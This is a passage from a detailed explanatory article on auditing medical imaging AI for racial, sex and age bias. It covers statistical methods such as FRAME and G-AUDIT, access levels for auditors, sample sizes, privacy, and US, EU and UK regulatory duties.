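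The smallest racial group in the data had 392 X-rays with an enlarged heart, 136 with pneumonia and only 20 with the rarest finding, a catch-all for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. Splitting the patients by hospital would reduce these numbers further. Even an audit of this size could therefore miss a difference of a few hundredths for common diseases and one of more than 0.1 for rare ones.

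False positive rates are easier to measure because they depend on healthy patients, who are usually more numerous. With 1,000 healthy patients and a rate of 25%, the confidence interval extends less than 3 percentage points either way.

Small groups also create the opposite problem, gaps that look like bias but are chance. Auditors commonly report the best group's result minus the worst group's. Even a perfectly fair model gets a positive number, because each group's result varies with the patients who happen to be in the test set. *FRAME* proposes calculating how large this number should be:

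1. Take the model's overall AUROC and assume that it is the true value for every group.
2. Draw a random result for each group, with the amount of random variation that its numbers of ill and healthy patients imply.
3. Subtract the lowest result from the highest.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and average.

Lotfinia and colleagues applied this to their 130 combinations of model and finding. The median race gap in AUROC was 0.082, compared with 0.034 expected by chance alone. For the rarest finding, the gap expected by chance was 0.083, more than the 0.077 they observed. Age gaps were a little smaller, with a median of 0.066, but only 0.014 was expected by chance because even the smallest age group was fairly large. The age gap exceeded the gap expected by chance in 116 of the 130 combinations, and the race gap did so in 79.

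The method needs only an overall result and the group sizes, so Lotfinia and colleagues could also check 89 gaps from nine published studies. Of the 53 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 40 were larger than chance would explain, compared with only one of the 36 gaps in AUROC. Shifted scores could produce this contrast, because they change error rates but not AUROC. The same contrast appeared within a single study of 656 skin photographs, where 11 of 16 gaps in error rates exceeded chance but none of the eight gaps in AUROC did. More than half of the 36 AUROC gaps came from one study of abdominal CT scans whose smallest groups had 75 to 127 cases, so the absence of a clear gap there is weak evidence of fairness. By contrast, the sensitivity of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease differed by 50 points between skin tones, far more than the 5.5 points expected by chance.

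Training adds another source of variation. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some networks three times, changing only the random seed, and the race gap in AUROC typically varied by 0.012 between runs. When diagnostic accuracy had to stay nearly the same, the best of the nine methods for reducing bias typically narrowed the gap by 0.005. A developer who retrains a model once and reports an improvement of that size may have measured only random variation between runs.

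### The injection experiment in *FRAME*

*FRAME* also compared how well a linear probe recovered race with the race gap that remained after the best correction. Across the 130 combinations, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Lotfinia and colleagues then deliberately added race information to two models by shifting the representations of the largest group in a random direction, shifting everyone else's the opposite way, and retraining the prediction layer.

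In RAD-DINO, the probe's AUROC for race rose from 0.87 to 0.94, while the average gap in diagnostic AUROC stayed at 0.077. In the other model, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and the gap did not change significantly (0.106 to 0.102). Deleting disease information from every group except the largest widened RAD-DINO's gap to 0.118. The same deletion had no effect on the other model, apparently because it did not remove the disease signal there.

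The unchanged gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the result was close to guaranteed. Shifting a whole group's representations by the same amount adds the same number to every member's raw score. This preserves the order within the group, and therefore its AUROC, unless retraining the prediction layer changes how it weighs everything else. *FRAME* proves this. A model that uses race to raise or lower a group's scores would change the group's false positive rate rather than its AUROC, so a stable AUROC gap does not rule this out. The added signal also had no connection with disease beyond the groups' existing differences in disease rates, so the experiment did not test a learned shortcut, as Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge.

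### Separate thresholds for each group

If the gap comes from shifted scores, the obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues tried this in the pooled data, aiming for 80% sensitivity in every group. The race gaps in sensitivity and the false positive rate each narrowed by about 7 points, but most of both gaps remained. The gap in calibration widened by 1.6 points.

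Recalibrating the scores separately for each group, so that a score of 20% would mean a 20% risk for everyone, narrowed the calibration gap by 7.7 points but widened the gap in sensitivity by 9.1 points and the gap in false positives by 10.2. When a disease is more common in one group, accurate probabilities are higher for that group, so more of its members, both ill and healthy, score above a shared threshold. A hospital usually can't have both scores that mean the same thing for everyone and equal error rates across groups, so it has to choose between them.

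Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list further objections to group thresholds. Each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and small groups have too few patients to set one reliably. People of the same background may describe their race differently. And if the model ranks patients in one group less accurately at every threshold, equalising both error rates means deliberately making worse decisions for the other group. Thresholds based on the X-ray view, as in Lotter's work, at least don't require the clinic to know anyone's race.

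### Age gaps in diagnosing pulmonary embolism

No choice of threshold would make some of the models in *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) perform acceptably. The audit tested three frozen foundation models on INSPECT, which pairs CT scans of the lung arteries with patients' health records. The main task was to detect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in those arteries.

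The models missed 63% to 80% of the clots in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in patients aged 75 to 90. This gap was larger than those for race, ethnicity and gender. An age gap also appeared in all seven of the audit's other tasks, which were to predict what would happen to patients later.

Two of the models, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, each had an AUROC of 0.508 among younger patients, barely better than guessing. A clinic that lowered the threshold until such a model detected 80% of young patients' clots would also flag roughly 80% of the young patients without one. The 0.508 figure may be unreliable if few young patients in the test set had clots. All three models were also mediocre across all patients, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.684, compared with 0.721 for an existing model built for the task.

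The third model, MedImageInsight, was easier to correct. Adversarial training against age cut its gap in missed clots from 33.3 points to 6.9 and lowered its AUROC by only 0.011. A smaller gap can mean fewer missed clots among the young or more among the old, so a hospital would need both rates to judge whether this is an improvement. The result also doesn't prove that age encoding caused the gap, because adversarial training narrowed gaps in Parikh and colleagues' X-ray models while leaving most of the encoding in place.

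### Better labels and smaller gaps

All these error rates depend on the labels treated as correct. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (2025), Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared two ways of getting labels from the reports for 243,331 Boston X-rays, the usual rule-based program and a large language model. With each set of labels, they trained an ordinary network and classifiers on top of three foundation models, then compared false positive rates between groups.

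| Model | Black–White gap, rule-based labels | Black–White gap, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.1 points | 5.4 points |
| RAD-DINO | 8.5 points | 6.8 points |
| CXR Foundation | 6.6 points | 5.4 points |

Gaps between the sexes started small, at 1.5 to 2 points, and shrank by about a quarter on average. The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 shrank the most, by 35% to 46%. Changing the labels thus reduced the gaps more than changing the backbone did, since the foundation models had about the same race gaps as the ordinary network.

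Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the language model labelled the scans more accurately and consistently. That is plausible, and training on better labels may have narrowed the gaps by making the models fairer. But if the new labels also served as the correct answers in the test, the gaps may have narrowed only because the models' errors were measured more accurately. In the invented example with groups A and B, halving the labelling errors would shrink the apparent gap from 12 points to 7 without any change to the model.

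An auditor can separate the two by scoring both versions of a model against one set of labels that radiologists made from the images. These labels could also include disease that the original reports missed, which no program can recover from those reports.

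## Auditing a product already in use

A hospital that buys an AI product usually sees only a score or a flag for each scan. If it also has reliable diagnoses, it can use these outputs to count errors by patient group. A probe needs the model's internal representations, which the vendor has to agree to provide. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) advises hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and supplies sample contract clauses and an equity checklist to use before buying.

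### What each level of access allows

| Access | Evidence of encoding | Evidence of use | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Traces that reach the scores | Cues the auditor can edit in the image | Unequal errors |
| Scores and representations | Probe on one layer | Weights of a linear prediction layer | Unequal errors |
| Full weights | Probes on every layer | Erasure and heat maps | Unequal errors |
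| Weights and training data | Probes on every layer | Retraining tests as well | Unequal errors and their likely causes |

The last column hardly changes because evidence of harm comes from patients rather than from inside the model. Unequal errors are also only a stand-in for harm. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had evaluations based on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

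An auditor who can see only a product's scores can still learn a little about what it encodes if it reports several findings. For example, a probe trained on 14 disease scores may recover a patient's sex. If the product works from the image alone, its internal representation must also contain that information. A failed probe would be only weak evidence that the representation lacks it, because 14 scores hold far less information than the 1,024 numbers they are computed from.

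Representations allow a proper probe, and together with the scores they can also reveal the prediction layer. If that layer is linear, each image gives one equation,

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w·z + b,

where s is the score. A representation of 1,024 numbers leaves 1,025 unknowns, so 1,025 sufficiently varied images are enough to solve for w and b. Scores rounded to whole percentages require more. The auditor can then calculate w·d, the difference in average raw scores between two patient groups, without asking the vendor for any weights.

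An auditor with the full weights can erase an attribute from the model's representations and run the altered representations through the original later layers. An auditor who also has the training data can run retraining tests, look for biased labels and check that none of the audit's patients were in the training set.

### Are scores enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a system's outputs. The paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, but several of its arguments apply to medical products. An auditor can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the result depends on which ones they choose. A vendor who knows the test can tune the product to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. When the product does fail, the auditor can't tell from the scores whether the fault lies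 in the classifier or in another component, such as a filter that rejects poor images.

They also argue that a probe can provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, a chatbot might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger reassurance than a set of even-handed answers. Probing for absence is less useful for medical images, because probes recover sex and race from most models, and a model may still encode them when a probe fails.

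In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every audit should at least test the model's outputs. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so inspecting the data or the training method cannot establish how the finished product behaves. Output tests examine the product itself and reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat them on a competitor's product or after an update. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need further access.

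The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An auditor needs a product's outputs to find out which patients it misdiagnoses, and access to the weights can't replace them. But outputs are seldom enough to find out whether race affects the score, because nobody knows how to edit only race on an X-ray. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit disclose what access the auditor had, which would at least let readers judge which of these claims the audit can support.

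Casper and colleagues give two reasons vendors may refuse more access. It could leak the model or trade secrets, and an audit could expose poor performance and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. They also cite Google's 2021 lobbying of the European Union, in which the company claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code.

Leaks are the easier problem to solve. A vendor can run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return only the results, or let auditors work on its premises under confidentiality agreements. Auditors can first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs would let an outsider reconstruct the model's parameters, as the equations for w and b illustrate. But those equations reveal only 1,025 of the roughly seven million parameters in a network like DenseNet-121. A greater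 risk is that a competitor collects enough representations to train an imitation. The vendor could reduce that risk by limiting the number of images.

### Choosing attributes with G-AUDIT

An auditor first has to decide which attributes to test. Race, sex and age are obvious candidates, but the scanner or clinic may be a more important source of error. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a screening method developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It ranks attributes by two measures calculated from a dataset, without using the product.

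Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the correct label. It comes from the mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where A is the attribute, Y the label and H a measure of uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues adjust the result for chance and for the number of categories. Suppose half the images in a collection show malignant skin lesions, and two cameras each took half of the images. If 50% of each camera's images are malignant, the camera's utility is zero. If the shares are 63% and 37%, its utility is about 0.05, and at 80% and 20% it is about 0.28.

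Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The auditor trains a network on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and repeats this with other parts held out until every image has a prediction. The score is the mutual information between the predicted and recorded values, adjusted in the same way.

The diagnosis can inflate this score if it is related to the attribute. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) showed this in an earlier version of the method, using an invented image flaw. The team left the images unchanged and labelled some as having the flaw, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks predicted the label well above chance because they had learned to recognise cancer. This effect disappeared once the team controlled for the diagnosis. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on malignant and benign images. A race probe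 can score too high for the same reason if a disease is more common in one racial group.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. For comparison, they froze a trained cancer classifier and fitted a linear probe for each attribute. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's members that the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that category.

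| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The cancer classifier encoded skin colour, with a probe F1 of 0.632, although skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in this dataset. An auditor who ranked attributes by probe score would put skin colour ahead of age, which did help. The F1 scores aren't strictly comparable across attributes, because guessing one of two sexes is easier than guessing one of 18 age bands.

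Year, height and width ranked highest on both measures together. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks could not measure the original height directly. The networks probably recognised the camera or clinic. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes such a case, in which one clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and another was a general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer.

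Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do by adding an artificial, easily visible mark to the images. They made the mark correlate with malignancy about as strongly as the real attributes did, trained a classifier, then reversed the correlation in the test images. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new hospital would seldom reverse a correlation completely.

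A product can still be racially biased when skin colour has a utility of 0.000. Utility measures whether skin colour predicts the diagnosis, not whether the dataset has enough images of dark skin for a model to learn from. It is also calculated for one attribute at a time. If darker skin were associated with malignancy at one clinic and with benign lesions at another, the two associations could cancel out overall, but a model that could identify the clinic could use both. The result applies to only one dataset, and in the HAM10000 collection of skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin colour second among their concerns, after the source of the image.

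G-AUDIT can also point to indirect sources of racial bias. In doctors' hospital notes, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for two of three tasks involving stigmatising language. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups and the sexes differently. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a shortcut or, like age, partly a sound basis for diagnosis.

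These figures come from a 2025 preprint. ICT&health reported in July 2026 that *npj Digital Medicine* had published the method, and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* lists the same three image attributes as the highest risks. An auditor without the vendor's training data can run G-AUDIT on the hospital's own test images. This won't show what the product learned, but it can identify correlations in the test set that might hide a shortcut.

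### Auditing a foundation model from its representations

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022; final version in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues audited CXR Foundation, a chest X-ray model, using images from Stanford. They did not have access to the model's weights, but outsiders could send it images through a programming interface and get representations back. The developers had trained it on more than 800,000 X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India.

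The team compared these with representations from the ordinary disease model in their other study. They drew 1,000 samples from each racial group and found the directions in which the representations varied most. Then they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether patient groups differed along each direction. For each model, they made 12 comparisons by race or sex along the three directions with the most variation. Ten showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four in the ordinary model.

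These counts are good evidence that the foundation model encoded race and sex along its main directions, but they don't measure how strongly. With 1,000 samples per group, a gap of only about 6 percentage points between the cumulative distributions is significant before correction for multiple tests. A probe's AUROC would have been easier to interpret.

Glocker and colleagues next trained three disease classifiers on the foundation model's representations, one linear and two with several layers. They balanced the test set and chose thresholds as in their other study, and measured performance as sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For pleural effusion, performance was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average.

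The figures for women need careful reading, because a positive "no finding" output means that the model clears the patient.

| Classifier | Healthy women cleared | Healthy men cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disease model | 78% | 82% |
| Foundation model, linear | 76% | 82% |
| Foundation model, three hidden layers | 74% | 83% |
| Foundation model, five hidden layers | 73% | 81% |

Healthy women had more false alarms than healthy men. But all four classifiers missed 19% to 21% of ill patients of either sex, so ill women were hardly more likely than ill men to be missed.

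The published intervals also seem too narrow. For the linear classifier, the paper reports that 80% of healthy Black patients were cleared, with an interval from 78% to 81%. The original test set has only 312 scans from such patients, which would normally give an interval of about 4 points either way. The team built the balanced set by drawing scans with replacement, and the calculation may have treated repeated scans as new ones. The largest gap between women and men, 9 points, is probably still too large to be due to chance.

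Glocker and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the encoded biases led to the unequal performance, because the two models also differed in their training data and in whether the backbone stayed frozen during disease training. The team acknowledges that freezing may explain part of the result. The foundation model's classifiers also performed worse overall. On Boston X-rays, Khosravi and colleagues later found a slightly smaller Black–White gap in false positive rates with CXR Foundation than with an ordinary network.

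The audit supports a claim about encoding and a claim about unequal errors in three classifiers that the auditors built themselves. A hospital using a product with the same backbone would still have to count that product's errors. Other probe studies, including those by Kim and colleagues, Askari and Golnari, and Khara and colleagues, also examined research networks or foundation models. None of these studies used probes to audit a commercially cleared product, so they don't show how such an audit would go with a real vendor.

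### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a hospital tests a product on 500 patients from one group and 3% of them have the disease. That gives 15 ill patients. If the product finds 12, its measured sensitivity is 80%. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.8, n = 15 and z = 1.96. The interval runs from about 55% to 93%. The product might be missing nearly half of the group's cases or hardly any.

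With 485 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 20% would have a margin of error of less than 4 percentage points, so the same audit could rule out a large excess of false alarms.

Estimating sensitivity with a confidence interval of 5 points either way takes about 246 ill patients, or 8,200 patients at a prevalence of 3%. Comparing two groups takes more. The auditor needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%. The Stanford test set that Glocker and colleagues used has 38,240 scans, but only 146 of them are of Black patients with a collapsed lung.

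The auditor can save time by searching the hospital's archive for known cases, because sensitivity is measured only on ill patients. But the archive contains only the cases doctors noticed. If they overlooked faint disease more often in one group, the remaining cases from that group will be unusually obvious, and the product will seem more sensitive for that group than it is. Pooling cases from several hospitals also avoids a long wait, but the auditor must then compare groups within each hospital.

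### Missing attribute records and privacy

Many audits fail at an earlier stage because nobody recorded the attribute. The University of Maryland's *AI in medical imaging could magnify inequities* (2023) reported that most crowdsourced medical image datasets lacked patient demographics. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of eye-disease AI studies from 2020 to 2023 reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

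Buyers of finished products may get even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan and found none that gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, looked for the same kind of results in published validation studies of commercial radiology products. In a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University, Walston described the problem as systemic and called for more thorough reporting.

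Dropping patients with incomplete records can distort an audit. Drenkow and colleagues excluded every skin image with any missing attribute. If a hospital records each of four attributes for 90% of patients, and the gaps are independent, only 66% of patients have all four. The other 34% may differ medically from them. For example, someone who arrives unconscious may have no race on file and also have advanced disease that is easy to see. Reporting patients with no recorded race as a separate group is safer than leaving them out.

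Guessing the missing values creates other errors. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients, and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of its members and 90% of everyone else. Half the patients it assigns to the group will not belong to it. If the product's sensitivity is 10 points lower for the group, the measured gap will be only about 5 points. An image-based race classifier could be worse, because it may respond to the same bedside X-rays or tubes that affect the diagnosis. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software don't allow inferred race or sex, so people who didn't report them are left out of the analysis.

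Asking patients directly is more accurate, but it creates a sensitive record that someone could leak or misuse. Some patients will decline to answer, and those who distrust the hospital may decline most often. If a published table shows only one patient with a particular combination of age, race and diagnosis, it may also identify that person to anyone who knows them.

A hospital can limit the privacy risk by collecting attributes only for an audit sample, storing them apart from names and deleting them afterwards. The vendor doesn't need the attributes. It can return a representation for each coded image, and the hospital can match the codes to its own records and train the probe itself. Deleting the attributes makes the audit harder to repeat, so the hospital has to decide in advance how long to keep them.

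### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes one version of a product, on particular equipment, with particular patients. A software update can change any of the audit's results. Lotfinia and colleagues found that even retraining with a different random seed can shift a race gap. Retraining also changes what each number in the representation stands for, so the old probe's weights no longer apply and the auditor must fit a new probe.

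The most efficient check after an update is to run the same images through both versions. Suppose the old version found 200 of a group's 250 ill patients and the new one finds 190. The confidence intervals for the two sensitivities, 80% and 76%, overlap. But if the old version found 12 patients that the new one missed, and the new one found only two that the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the versions were equally sensitive. The hospital should keep these images private, since a vendor could tune the product to them.

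After a hospital replaces a scanner, the new audit needs images from the new machine because old images can't show its effect. In the Japanese review, one product for detecting lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. If the replaced scanner is at a clinic that serves mostly one community, such a difference can create a gap in the product's performance between patient groups even though the software hasn't changed.

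A change in patients can make the product's flags less reliable even when sensitivity stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 20%. If 10% of patients are ill, 31% of those flagged have the disease. If the hospital starts screening people without symptoms and only 3% are ill, that figure drops to 11%. The new patients may also have milder disease, which lowers sensitivity.

Repeating the audit every year regardless of changes is less useful for small groups. If a hospital sees 2,000 patients a year from a group and 3% of them are ill, it gains only 60 cases a year. At a sensitivity of 80%, each year's estimate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so most of the change from year to year would be noise. Combining data from the years between major changes gives a more precise estimate, but problems are found later.

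## What regulators can conclude from a probe

The main rules on medical AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require evidence of how a product performs, a description of its data or a plan for managing risk. None requires a developer to probe a model's representations, so regulators will usually see a probe result only if they ask for it or a company volunteers it.

The table is current as of early December 2026. Guidance describes what a regulator would like to see, but only laws and regulations bind a company or hospital.

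| Rule or document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations for types of imaging software | Binding | Accuracy in important subsets of cases |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, not binding | Tests for each planned update |
| FDA guidance on AI device software | Draft | Subgroup results, data description, model card |
| US Section 1557 rule | Binding | Efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
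| US health IT transparency rule | Binding until 28 December 2026 | Data, validation and risks of predictive tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 | Examining data for bias and correcting it |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | In force | Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | Safety, performance and monitoring after sale |

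### Device review in the United States

The FDA has separate binding regulations for several types of imaging software. One covers triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list. The company's test set must contain enough cases from each important subset to estimate the software's accuracy on that subset and the uncertainty of the estimate. Examples in the regulation include subsets based on associated diseases and how staff took the image. The regulation doesn't mention race or sex, but a reviewer could treat either as defining an important subset.

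Companies often update AI products after sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get these updates authorised in advance. The company submits a plan that describes each planned change, how it will test the change and what risks it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). For example, a company might plan to retrain a model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85% in both men and women. It could include a probe for the scanner in the plan, but it doesn't have to.

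The FDA says its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" (quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens). Guidance still influences what companies submit, because a reviewer can ask for the information it recommends when reviewing a particular product.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses bias more directly. It recommends reporting results for patient subgroups and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's data, performance and limits. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit.

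### What US hospitals must do

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It binds the hospital that uses a product, but usually not the company that sold it. A 2024 regulation, § 92.210, applies the law to "patient care decision support tools". That term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

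Section 92.210 bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. An X-ray model that receives only pixels has no input variable for race. The regulation doesn't define "factor," so the word could arguably cover an internal representation from which a probe recovers race, but nearly every imaging model would then qualify. The ban on discrimination applies whether or not the model uses such a factor.

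In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the same regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the rule itself, § 92.210, isn't among the provisions that a Federal Register notice (2026) lists as struck down. Hospitals have had to comply with it since May 2025. However, the American College of Radiology warned that future enforcement was unclear because the health department had been reorganised and had removed several online compliance resources.

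A separate rule for electronic health records gave hospitals some of the information they need to comply. Since January 2025, certified record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses specific demographic data. A developer could truthfully have reported that a model that infers race from pixels used no such data. The rule also did not cover products that hospitals buy separately from their record software, including many imaging tools.

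This requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when the HTI-5 rule takes effect (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The health IT office's original proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, compared with 14 in the final rule. Both versions dropped the AI disclosures.

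The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, replies that the main readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams, and that many of these tools fall outside FDA review. The reply is persuasive because the nondiscrimination rule depends partly on disclosure. When the health department judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination. Hospitals will now have to obtain that information through their contracts.

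### The EU's bias duties and their new date

The EU AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body (an outside certifier) must assess under the EU's device regulations. Most diagnostic imaging software falls into this group.

Article 10 requires the developer to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the intended patients and the setting where the product will be used, so differences between hospitals are relevant as well as race and sex. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give performance for specific groups where appropriate. A developer could use a probe to help meet these duties, but neither article requires one.

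The duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed them to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. Many products now in hospitals could therefore avoid Article 10 for years.

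The duties could still be reduced. The amendment lets the European Commission limit an AI Act requirement where product law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving the device regulations to a different part of the Act's annex. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products listed there, though the laws covering those products must eventually include corresponding requirements.

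The Act comes closest to internal testing where it lets a notified body request access to a trained model and its parameters. The body must give reasons for the request, and can make it only if other ways of checking the product prove insufficient. With access, it could run a probe, erase an attribute or inspect the prediction layer without the company's help, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run.

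Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as a special category with extra protection. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets developers and hospitals use such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies strong security, including replacing names with codes.
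- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. A hospital would break the ban by sending a vendor its patients' race, so training the probe itself is safer. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an auditor needs no exemption to use those labels, although the scans themselves are health data.

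Probing fits the necessity condition less well than counting errors does, because the law permits the use of race data to detect bias, whereas a probe detects whether a model encodes race. An organisation could more easily justify collecting race data to compare missed diagnoses across racial groups, then using the same records for a probe. The Act doesn't require hospitals to do either, since Article 4a states that its permission for them creates no duty to look for bias.

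### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and since June 2025 they have had stricter duties to monitor it after sale. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published non-binding principles for good machine learning practice, which call for test data that represent the intended patients. Neither the regulations nor the principles require a probe.

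### Why encoding doesn't settle a discrimination claim

Discrimination law is about how an organisation treats people and how its practices affect them, and a probe measures neither. The legal tests differ in what a patient has to prove, but showing that a model encodes a sensitive attribute is not enough to satisfy any of them.

For race, Section 1557 borrows from Title VI, a US civil rights law of 1964. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Courts have disagreed about whether that limit applies to every claim under Section 1557. Where it does, the patient must show that the hospital acted because of race. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that knowing a policy will hurt one group more is not enough to prove intent. Evidence that a hospital kept using a model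 after seeing a positive probe therefore doesn't prove intentional discrimination by itself.

American regulators have also used a test called disparate impact, which doesn't depend on intent. Under this test, they consider whether a practice harms one group disproportionately, whether the organisation has a good justification, and whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm. Under an executive order of April 2025, federal agencies must give this kind of enforcement low priority, so a federal case based only on unequal errors is now less likely.

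The EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers healthcare, separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. British law has similar tests. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group.

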